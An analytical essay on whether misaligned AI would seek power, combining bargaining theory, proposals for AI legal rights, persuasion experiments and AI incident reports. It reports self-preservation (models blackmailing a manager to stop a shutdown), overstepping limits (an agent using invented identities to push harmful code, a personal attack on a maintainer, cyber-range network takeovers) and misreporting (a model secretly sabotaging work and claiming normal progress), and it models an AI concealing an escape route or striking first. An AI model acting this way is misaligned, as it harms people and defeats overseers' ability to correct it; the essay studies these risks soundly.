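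If that is right, we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, then we can't learn much about what an agent wants by counting states. Thorstad makes the same point about people. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him less likely to help her across.

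This is a strong objection to treating an AI system's goals as a random draw. It doesn't show that training will produce good goals, because Thorstad learned to help old ladies from an upbringing that we know works fairly well. Sharadin (2024) also reaches a reassuring conclusion, arguing that theories of what it means to promote a goal undermine the alarming versions of instrumental convergence.

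### Taking what people need

Levinstein and Rushing accept that a system could harm people without wanting power over them, by using up materials they need or killing them as a side effect.

Thorstad describes a formal model of this that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built in 2015. They divide the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximize the regions' total value by its own standards. The agent prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if the resources would be more useful elsewhere.

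Suppose the π calculator cares only about its data centre, and farms in a nearby valley use a lot of electricity. Taking the electricity would bring the system a benefit of 9 and a loss of 1, so it takes it, and the farmers lose their farms even though the system has no interest in them. If fighting the farmers would bring it a loss of 12, it would leave them alone unless it could weaken them first. Its desire for power over nature would then give it a reason to want power over other agents.

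The result depends on the system being completely indifferent to people. If it also valued leaving the farms alone at 10, it would leave them alone without any threat from the farmers. The model shows what an agent that doesn't care about people would do, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's question of whether AI systems will care so little. The system might also buy the electricity.

### One exception among many

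Thorstad's third claim is about "a wide range" of agents, but Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some misaligned systems seek power over people. Similarly, one person can turn a country into a dictatorship, even though very few people want to be dictators. Tarsney makes a similar point about probability. Even if the first superintelligent agent were no more likely to seek power than not, he writes, that "would be more than enough to worry about".

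Suppose companies deploy 200 systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of wanting to control humanity. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. This is a real weakness in the reassuring view, but the result depends mostly on the 1% figure. If each system's chance were one in a million, the chance that at least one wanted control would be about 0.02%. Proponents of instrumental convergence have used that thesis to argue that each system's chance is high, and if Thorstad and Gallow are right, they need some other reason.

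The 200 systems are also unlikely to be independent. If they were twenty copies each of ten models, the chance that at least one model had the dangerous goal would be about 10%. But if one did, all its copies would have the goal, so people would face twenty hostile systems at once.

One power-seeking system among 200 is enough for a catastrophe only if it can overcome people and perhaps the other 199 systems as well. Many people have wanted to rule the world, and the rest have so far prevented it. A system could still succeed if it got so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and Tarsney expects power to be most tempting in that situation.

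### Measuring the desire for control

Gallow ends by calling for careful empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything. One early attempt was MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark that scores language models on their choices in text-based games. Ngo and colleagues report a 2023 finding that models fine-tuned for a game's reward took the most power-seeking actions.

This suggests that rewarding a model for success can make it seek power, at least in fiction, but it doesn't show which kind of power the model sought. Any single score for power-seeking will rate a model that buys a warehouse much like one that blackmails a mayor, and the dispute between Carlsmith and his critics is largely about that difference.

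To test whether an AI system wants control over people for its own sake or only as a means, a researcher could have it run a delivery service that is falling behind. The system could either buy more vans or get into the dispatcher's account and overrule his decisions. If it takes over the account only when vans are expensive, it is treating control of the dispatcher as one tool among others. If it does so even when vans are cheap, something in its training has made control attractive in itself. The researcher could then give the dispatcher the ability to cancel the whole service and see whether the system becomes more inclined to control him.

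The results could still be misleading, because a model that left the dispatcher's account alone might have good values or might have recognised the test. Ngo and colleagues warn that punishing a model for visible power-seeking might teach it to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching. The researcher should also let the model offer the dispatcher money, since a model that can pay for what it needs may have no reason to take over his account.

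## The view that bargaining is cheaper than conquest

An AI system that pays a dispatcher for the use of his account avoids a struggle over it. Some writers think misaligned AI systems will usually bargain for this reason. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so even two agents with opposite goals can usually find a deal that suits them both better than a fight. If these writers are right, an AI system that cared nothing for people might still trade with them and obey the law.

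### The price of a fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when both sides know beforehand that they will suffer losses. They could agree in advance to whatever settlement the war would produce and avoid those losses. He thought that to explain a war, we have to show why the two sides didn't reach a settlement both would have preferred, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

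Suppose the landowner and the town both claim 100 units of river water. If they fight, she has a 60% chance of winning it all, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. On average she gets 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and the town gets 40 − 10 = 30. Both sides would therefore do better to agree on any division that gives her more than 50 units and less than 70.

If side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer a peaceful split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, so a more costly war leaves more room for a deal. A larger share of the prize for one side means a smaller share for the other, but both can gain from a deal because it avoids the cost of fighting.

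Fearon's result assumes that each side has some true probability of winning, that neither side enjoys gambling with high stakes, and that they can divide the prize. An AI system that wanted the whole river or nothing would violate the second assumption, because a compromise would be worth nothing to it.

The third assumption looks doubtful when the dispute is about control, because the landowner and the town can't both have the final say over the sluice. Fearon replied that people can usually solve this with side payments or lotteries. For example, Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The landowner and the town could draw lots for the sluice, giving her a 60% chance, but the loser would then have a reason to fight. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, which arise when the sides can't rely on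 each other to keep an agreement.

### Secrets

The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose each would lose 10 units by fighting, whatever the outcome. If the landowner and the town are both certain of victory, each expects 90 units from fighting, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both. A deal becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120%. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each benefits from seeming stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

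This can lead to war even when both sides reason perfectly. Suppose the landowner makes one final demand without knowing how much a fight would cost the town, and thinks any figure from 0 to 40 equally likely. If she demands 60 units, the town will certainly accept, because even a town that could fight at no cost would expect only 40 from a war. But demanding 75 gets her about 65.6 on average, even though the town will then fight if its cost is below 15, which has a 37.5% chance. Talking beforehand wouldn't help, since the town would say its cost was low whether or not it was. Fearon proved that in a game like this, announcements that cost nothing to make leave the risk of war unchanged.

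Evidence of an advantage would be more convincing than an announcement, but revealing the evidence can destroy the advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan offered Russia several compromises, which Russia refused largely because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan knew much more about both armies than Russia did, but to convince the Russians it would have had to explain how it planned to win, and they could then have prepared for it.

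An AI system that has found a way to escape from its developers' computers would be in Japan's position. It might get a good deal if the developers believed it could leave. But if it proved this by describing the security flaw, they would fix the flaw and have no more reason to bargain. The developers have a similar problem with hidden monitoring, because using it as a warning would teach the system what to avoid.

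### The commitment problem

Bargaining can fail even when neither side has secrets. Suppose people and an AI system have to divide 100 units of resources this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both years' resources, and each side would lose 10 units in any war. People have a 90% chance of winning now, but the system is improving quickly, so their chance will fall to 20% next year.

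If people fight now, they expect 90% of 200, minus 10, which is 170. If they wait, the system can give them at most 100 units this year. Next year it will need to offer them only a little more than 10, because they could then expect only 10 from fighting. Peace is worth at most about 110 to them, so they attack.

Yet both sides would prefer a deal. The system expects only 10 units from a war now (10% of 200, minus 10). It would gladly let people have 100 units this year and 80 next year, leaving 180 for people and 20 for itself. The deal fails because nothing will make the system hand over the 80 next year. In Fearon's account, the weakening side understands its rival's motives perfectly and need not expect an attack, but it fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

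If developers' safeguards are improving faster than their system, the system has a reason to fight early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to governments, arguing that war is a significant risk before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

A side that is getting stronger can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up some of its new strength. For example, an AI system might agree to run on fewer computers. But a concession can also make the problem worse if it strengthens the side that receives it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Both governments had wanted to avoid the war that followed. The concession an AI system would most want is probably computing power, which would strengthen its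 position in the next round of bargaining.

Fearon gives another example with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Neither can deter a betrayal by threatening to retaliate later, because the victim would be dead.

Suppose the landowner has a 75% chance of beating the town if she attacks first and a 45% chance if the town does. She needs at least 65 units to leave the town alone, and the town needs at least 45 to leave her alone, but there are only 100 units to divide. No deal can work when the advantage of striking first, here 30 percentage points, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Fearon doubted that this had often caused wars by itself, since the European powers had lived at peace for years with the weapons they used in 1914. But a weapon that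 killed everyone at the same moment, as in Yudkowsky's story, would give a far greater advantage to whoever struck first.

### Rights for AI systems

Strangers within a country can make deals because a court will usually enforce them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting advanced AI systems use the same courts, with the right to make contracts, own property and sue over basic wrongs, as corporations already can. Their argument is about human safety, and they don't assume that AI systems are conscious.

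The law now treats an AI system as its developer's property. If a system shares 40% of its developer's goals, the developer will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. A system that expects this has a reason to resist, and the government would probably help the developer overcome that resistance. The developer also gets most of the benefit from shutting the system down, while everyone bears the risk of retaliation. The developer may therefore start a conflict that would do people as a whole more harm than good.

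Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which people and AI each choose whether to attack the other. They define an attack broadly, so shutting down or retraining a system counts as one. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects people to destroy it if they can.

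A law against deleting or retraining AI systems would help only a little. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under such a law, an AI that obeys would get a payoff of 1,500, even if people worked it as hard as they could. That is better than the 1,000 it would get from a fight, so it obeys. But it would rebel if it expected 1,600 from a fight, and nobody knows the real numbers. People would also struggle to convince the AI that they would keep respecting these rights as it improved. Salib and Goldstein attribute both weaknesses to the rights being roughly zero-sum, since the AI gains only what people give up.

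Contracts between humans and AIs can leave both sides better off. For example, people might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since a side that had been destroyed could not sue. Salib and Goldstein instead expect billions of small trades to make peace so valuable that neither side would want to end it.

In their table, a side that attacks a peaceful partner gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, so continued trade has to be worth more than 2,000 to prevent the attack. If each side gained 101 a year from trade and counted each year's gain at 95% of the one before, future trade would be worth 2,020 in total, and neither side would want to attack first. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to fight, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing, so trade gives each side a good reason to keep the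 peace only if it trusts the other to do the same.

Property would also give AI systems something to lose, so courts could fine them for fraud or violence. This works only as long as people honour the rights and the systems need the courts. Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI of "moderate power", roughly as capable as people, give or take a wide margin. People can switch off a weaker system, and a much stronger one might neither need nor fear people.

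### Barnett's comparison with people

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett predicts that AI systems with different goals from ours will mostly try to join society by campaigning for legal rights, taking jobs and exchanging their work for property. Because trade and specialisation create wealth, he thinks such systems could well leave people better off overall.

Barnett made a related argument in reply to Carlsmith. A system that wants paperclips can try to conquer the world and take everyone's property, or it can get rich lawfully and buy a huge number of paperclips. War is wasteful and risky, and other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist a conqueror. Barnett expects that a great war, if one happened, would have people and AI systems on both sides.

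Barnett also thinks that the argument for expecting conquest predicts far more attempts at it than we have seen, because it implies that agents generally try to overpower anyone whose values differ from their own. For example, almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, but other people haven't disempowered him.

This is a good objection to the claim that different values are enough to cause conquest. But Barnett and the people around him live under the same laws, and none of them could overpower all the rest. European empires conquered many peoples who had weaker weapons, and often traded with them too. An AI system might start out in a position like Barnett's and later be in one more like an empire's.

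### When a takeover is worth trying

Carlsmith has called the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his report on power-seeking. He later described more carefully what must be true for a system to attempt a takeover. It must be able to make plans, including plans for taking over, and carry them out consistently. It must care about some result in the world that is far enough in the future for a takeover to help achieve it. And its best takeover plan must be more attractive to it than its best peaceful alternative.

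Carlsmith names five things that affect this last comparison. If the system weighs them by their probabilities, it will attempt a takeover when

p × (W − I) + (1 − p) × F > A

Here p is the AI's chance of success, and W is the value it puts on the world it would control afterwards, which may be low if winning means wrecking that world. I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to win, such as lying or killing. F is the value of trying and failing, and A is the value of its best peaceful alternative.

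Suppose W is 100, I is 10, F is −50 and A is 60. The system should try only if its chance of success is above about 79%, compared with 60% if I and F were both 0. Legal rights would raise A, and a fine or the loss of property would lower F.

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AI will be able to take over very easily, and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, the consequences of failure hardly affect the AI's decision. If there are many ways to succeed, the AI can probably find one that it doesn't mind using. It will then attempt a takeover if it sees even a slight advantage in doing so.

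Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip shows how much the argument depends on this assumption. The AI takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If it is already 99.9% sure, a takeover could raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a 1% chance of provoking people into destroying the paperclip would be enough to deter it.

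One reader objected that the best peaceful alternative would be worth almost nothing to a misaligned system, because the system would share hardly any of our values and people couldn't credibly promise it part of the future. The second reason is Fearon's commitment problem.

### As the gap in strength widens

In Fearon's model, a stronger AI will accept no less from bargaining with people than it expects from a war. If there are 100 units to divide, the most that people can keep is therefore their percentage chance of winning plus the cost that a war would impose on the AI.

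| System's chance of winning | War's cost to the system | Least the system will accept | Most people can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 5 | 85 | 15 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

However strong one side is, there is still a deal that both sides prefer to war. Barnett similarly argued that the advantage of conquest over compromise can shrink as conquest gets easier. A system that can get 98 of 100 units by bargaining has little to gain by fighting for the other 2. But 2 units may not be enough for people to live on.

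The model leaves out what people can produce. In the third row of the table, people could keep as much as 7 units if their work adds 5 that the system would lose by removing them. Salib and Goldstein think that people's work could stay valuable even after AI becomes better than people at every job. Suppose a robot can inspect a pipe in an hour and a person needs five. If the robot could earn $1,000 in that hour doing something else, the system should be willing to pay the person up to $1,000 to inspect the pipe.

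The case for trading with people works while robots are scarce. Once the system can hire another robot for $5 an hour, it won't pay a person more than $5 for five hours of work that the robot could do in one. Even when the system gains more by trading with people than by leaving them alone, it may gain still more by taking what they have. If a man's work is worth $10 a day to the system, and the land and electricity he uses would be worth $50 a day, the system gains by removing him unless doing so costs more than the $40 a day it would gain.

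Barnett accepts that AI systems might lawfully end up with almost all the wealth. He thinks this would be much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself, partly because he imagines future AI systems with rich conscious lives. A critic replied with a story in which AI systems get politicians to legalise heat pollution and then cover the sea floor with factories that boil the oceans. Barnett said he would count that as violent and unlawful, but his forecast still depends heavily on who can change the law. If AI systems can, their obeying it may protect people very little.

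Other AI systems might defend the law if each feared what a conqueror would do to it next. This could protect people even after they became very weak, as a small country can survive between large ones. But the strong systems could also make a deal among themselves that left people out, as Yudkowsky expects.

A wide gap in power also makes promises harder to trust. People would do best to bargain while they were still strong, but they would need the agreement most once they no longer were. A system that strongly disliked breaking its word might keep the agreement anyway. People could rely on this only if they knew that the dislike was real and that the system would pass it on to whatever replaced it.

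## Evidence on how well AI systems persuade, deceive and coerce people

An AI system's promises, lies and threats work only if people respond as intended, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do. Changing someone's opinion, getting them to do one particular thing, and keeping an organisation obedient for years are very different. An AI system trying to rule people would need to do the last, but most of the evidence is about opinions.

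### Changing opinions

In the largest of these studies, nearly 77,000 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 AI models (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). Participants first rated how strongly they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model then tried to persuade them in a text conversation lasting about nine minutes, and they rated the statement again. People in the control group had no persuasive conversation.

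On average, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points further than the control group's. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. These are points on a scale of agreement, not percentages of people who changed sides.

The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Those told to use facts and evidence moved opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given only the basic instruction. Giving a model information about the listener, such as their age, party and reasons for their view, added less than half a point on average.

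This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of people as machinery that a clever system can manipulate. The models persuaded people by offering plenty of information and arguments, rather than by finding each person's weak spot. But they knew only a few facts about each person, and a system that had read ten years of someone's email might be much better at tailoring its arguments to them.

Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But inaccurate claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive, since a model was no more persuasive when researchers told it to make things up.

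Persuasive ability also doesn't seem limited to the largest models. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that using ten times as much computing power in training would increase a model's persuasive effect by only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. A small model that anyone can download did about as well as one version of GPT-4o once the researchers added a method for choosing its most persuasive replies. A misaligned system's rivals, and the people opposing it, might therefore have equally persuasive AI.

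### Champions and canvassers

The 2025 study compared AI with no persuasion, so it didn't show whether a skilled person would have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by a team that Hackenburg also led, tested this in experiments with 6,923 people. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text for about 14 minutes with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, without being told which. The control group instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

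The best human persuaders could win £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
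| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their score rose to 9.7 points, the best human result, but the AI in the same experiment still scored 4.1 points higher.

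The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The debaters matched it only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of 37. So the AI seems to have been about as good as a champion debater, but able to say far more in the same time. That advantage might be much smaller in a meeting or a phone call, where the AI could speak only about as fast as a person.

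The participants were paid and had agreed to talk to a stranger. Outside the study, people can close the chat window, and they may trust a friend or a doctor more than a stranger, even one who offers many facts.

### How long it lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 2025 study still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. The 2026 researchers contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

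People who have been convinced in a quarter of an hour mostly seem to drift back, but an AI system could talk to them again. If it added 10 points every month, and 40% of the total shift lasted until the next conversation, opinions would eventually swing between about 7 and 17 points above where they started. This assumes that a fifth conversation works as well as the first, and the 2026 team says researchers still need to test repeated conversations.

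The fading of persuasion matters much less when people make a decision once and can't easily reverse it. If the town votes on the landowner's dam on Thursday, she needs people to agree with her that day, and it may not matter if they change their minds later.

Her opponents could use AI too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that power could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. If one misaligned model were writing for both sides, it might be able to tilt the contest similarly, by arguing slightly less well for one of them.

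### Getting someone to act

People don't always act on their opinions, and the conversations that change opinions most may not be the ones that get people to act. The 2026 team's last experiment therefore measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Beforehand, some had talked to an AI, some to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and some to an AI about something unrelated.

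The canvassers raised donations by 6.6p per person compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. This time they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

This is good evidence that an AI can get a stranger to do something small, legal and kind straight away. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that tests require people to give up at most something small applies here too, and we can't infer that the same AI could get an engineer to hand over a password or an officer to disobey an order.

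The best-known example of an AI getting a person to break the rules, GPT-4's lie to get a CAPTCHA solved, is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reports that a researcher suggested hiring someone through the website TaskRabbit and had to use the site on the model's behalf.

### Blackmail in a staged company

The main evidence on coercion is *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants in simulated companies. In one scenario, as The Decoder reported, the model read that a manager was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 wrote to him, threatening to reveal the affair unless he stopped the shutdown. According to the Institute for Law & AI, five models from five companies chose blackmail between 79%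 and 96% of the time.

The models did several things that coercion requires. They worked out who could stop the shutdown, found something he feared losing, and asked for something he could give. But the manager was fictional, so the experiment couldn't show whether a real one would have given in. A real manager might have doubted that an email assistant would carry out its threat, or that it would keep quiet if he complied. He might also have told his wife, or unplugged the computer.

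Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, criticised the experiment for a different reason. They thought it was weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use, because the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to attack anyone in real life.

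The post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* replies that models from every major developer behaved in much the same way, which would be odd if the result were a fluke. This is a fair point about whether the behaviour was real, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would appear elsewhere, because all the models were given the same unusual situation.

Anthropic has since looked for the cause. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the company's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which hadn't taught the model how to behave when it could act on its own. They think the model treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to. Training it on examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations only reduced bad behaviour on three such tests from 22% to 15%. When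 the examples also explained why the assistant resisted, the rate fell to about 3%.

Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the company's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this test. But avoiding blackmail in this test doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did.

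Other researchers have rerun the blackmail scenario, with mixed results. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) got four openly available models to produce examples of blackmail, then regenerated the models' written reasoning many times from different points. Removing sentences about wanting to survive had almost no effect on whether a model went on to blackmail, while removing sentences in which it made a plan had a larger effect. The statements about survival may therefore have been excuses rather than causes, although a model could be influenced by something it never writes down.

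*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small test in which none of 48 runs of the blackmail scenario and a related one about leaking company secrets ended in harm. The models may have become safer, or they may have encountered the blackmail scenario before, since it is now famous. The researchers say a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

This is mostly evidence about whether AI systems would try to get power over people, as Carlsmith's argument requires. Someone who already assumes that a system is misaligned and willing to threaten people will want to know whether its threats would work, which experiments with a simulated manager can't show.

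At least one AI agent has tried to coerce a real person. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. This was clumsy coercion, since the agent had already done the harm. The volunteer had a reason to give in only if he expected more attacks and thought that giving in would prevent them.

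### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 AISI found that agents it was testing had tried to deceive real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models, with access to the open internet and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the internet. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times.

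In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a publicly shared program. It looked up the program's maintainers, invented several false identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited what it had written earlier to look harmless. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened the code in a protected environment. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

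Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it did so because it was persistent and the task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led it to believe there was no permitted solution. But it also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test.

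There was no comparison group, and one refusal is weak evidence of how often this approach would succeed. An agent could try many projects until it found a careless maintainer, but each attempt would add to the risk of exposure, as it would for a system that backs many would-be rulers. AISI says that in several cases the difference between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's alertness rather than on any technical barrier.

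The false identities imitated support that the agent lacked. One stranger asking for a change is easy to ignore, but several who seem to agree look like a community. A human fraudster can also invent supporters, but he has to write every message himself, while an AI can play all the parts at once. If people learn to expect this, agreement among strangers online will persuade them less.

Keeping up a deception inside a team may be harder, because colleagues can ask questions about the deceiver's first account. Lynch and colleagues placed models in a simulated research group running an experiment that the models had reasons to object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so secretly in 200 runs between them. In one run, Gemini reported that the work had gone normally, but admitted what it had done when the project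 leader asked precise questions about it. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce this kind of failure, and Gemini often remarked that it might be in a test, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Keeping an organisation obedient

None of these studies tests whether an AI system could keep an organisation obedient over time. The longest follow-up was ten months, and it measured the opinions of separate individuals who had never met. Members of an organisation compare what they have been told, watch whether others are complying, and can act together if they decide they have been cheated. An AI could be better than any person at persuading individual members and still fail once they talked to each other. It could also do better with a group than with individuals, if each member complied because the others seemed to.

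Better experiments are possible at each level. To test whether AI can get people to do things that matter, companies could extend the exercises in which security testers, with management's permission, try to talk employees into breaking a rule. They could randomly assign employees to an AI or an experienced human tester, then count how many broke the rule and how many reported the attempt. Reports matter because a system that succeeds with one employee in ten may soon be stopped if two others report it.

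Researchers could study threats by giving each participant £10 and having an AI or a human opponent threaten to take £5 away unless the participant did an hour of dull work. A third group would receive the same threat in a printed notice, to show whether an opponent's skill adds anything to the threat itself. In half of the cases, the rules would prevent the opponent from taking the money after the participant had complied. If that made people much more likely to comply, an AI that nobody trusts would be at a serious disadvantage in making threats. The experiment couldn't show how people respond to threats against their families, which ethics committees would not allow researchers to test.

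Measuring obedience would take a longer experiment. Researchers could hire 900 people to work in 90 groups of ten for three months. A third of the groups would have an AI manager, a third an experienced human manager, and a third only a written set of rules. The managers would have equal budgets for bonuses and would try to keep their groups following a rule that cost each member some pay. Members could talk privately and vote each week on whether to dismiss the manager. Halfway through, the researchers would let one member discover that the manager had misled the group about the rule.

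The main result would be how many groups were still following the rule at the end. Because the members of a group influence each other, the experiment would produce 90 independent results rather than 900, so it could detect only fairly large differences between the managers. Participants would have to consent beforehand to possibly being misled by their manager, which would make them more suspicious than most employees. They could also leave whenever they liked, whereas people who depended on an AI system for their electricity or wages might not be able to.

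## Evidence on how far AI systems can act on the world without people

An AI system that couldn't keep people obedient would have to manage without them. AI systems can now take control of some computer networks without human help, but they still depend on people to carry, repair and build almost everything.

### Computers, between things and people

Suppose the landowner fits her sluice with a computer-controlled motor. An intruder who breaks into the computer can open the sluice from another continent, which is power over nature. He can also gain power over people by reading her letters and threatening to publish them, or by ordering cement in her name, which the builders will deliver because they think the order is hers.

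The computer follows whatever instructions it is given, so the intruder doesn't have to persuade or frighten it. But the landowner may notice him and change the password or unplug the computer. Breaking into a network is therefore a decision against nature only while nobody is defending the network.

AISI tests AI systems on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first AI to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. No one defended the network, and the model faced no penalty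 for setting off alarms.

A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, though it got stuck among the ordinary office computers and never properly faced the industrial ones. A newer version of the model finished it the following month, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

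The hardest range, Zero Energy, had separate networks for office work, administration and research, and attack-detection software on its computers. AISI hadn't planted a weakness for the models to find, and the models started without a password. They had to recover a scrambled copy of the research network's administrator password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

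| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (December) | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 12 of 12 |

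GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed Zero Energy every time, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it nearly completes The Last Ones. Zero Energy took five months to design and build. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. She also lists limitations of the test. A mistake in the set-up let the models pass themselves off as computers inside the network, so they could skip the outer defences. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and no security team was watching.

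The lack of a security team matters most for the question of power over agents. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With no one watching the network, the slower model's runs only took longer and cost $261 more. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, the faster model would escape notice about 20% of the time and the slower one about 1% of the time.

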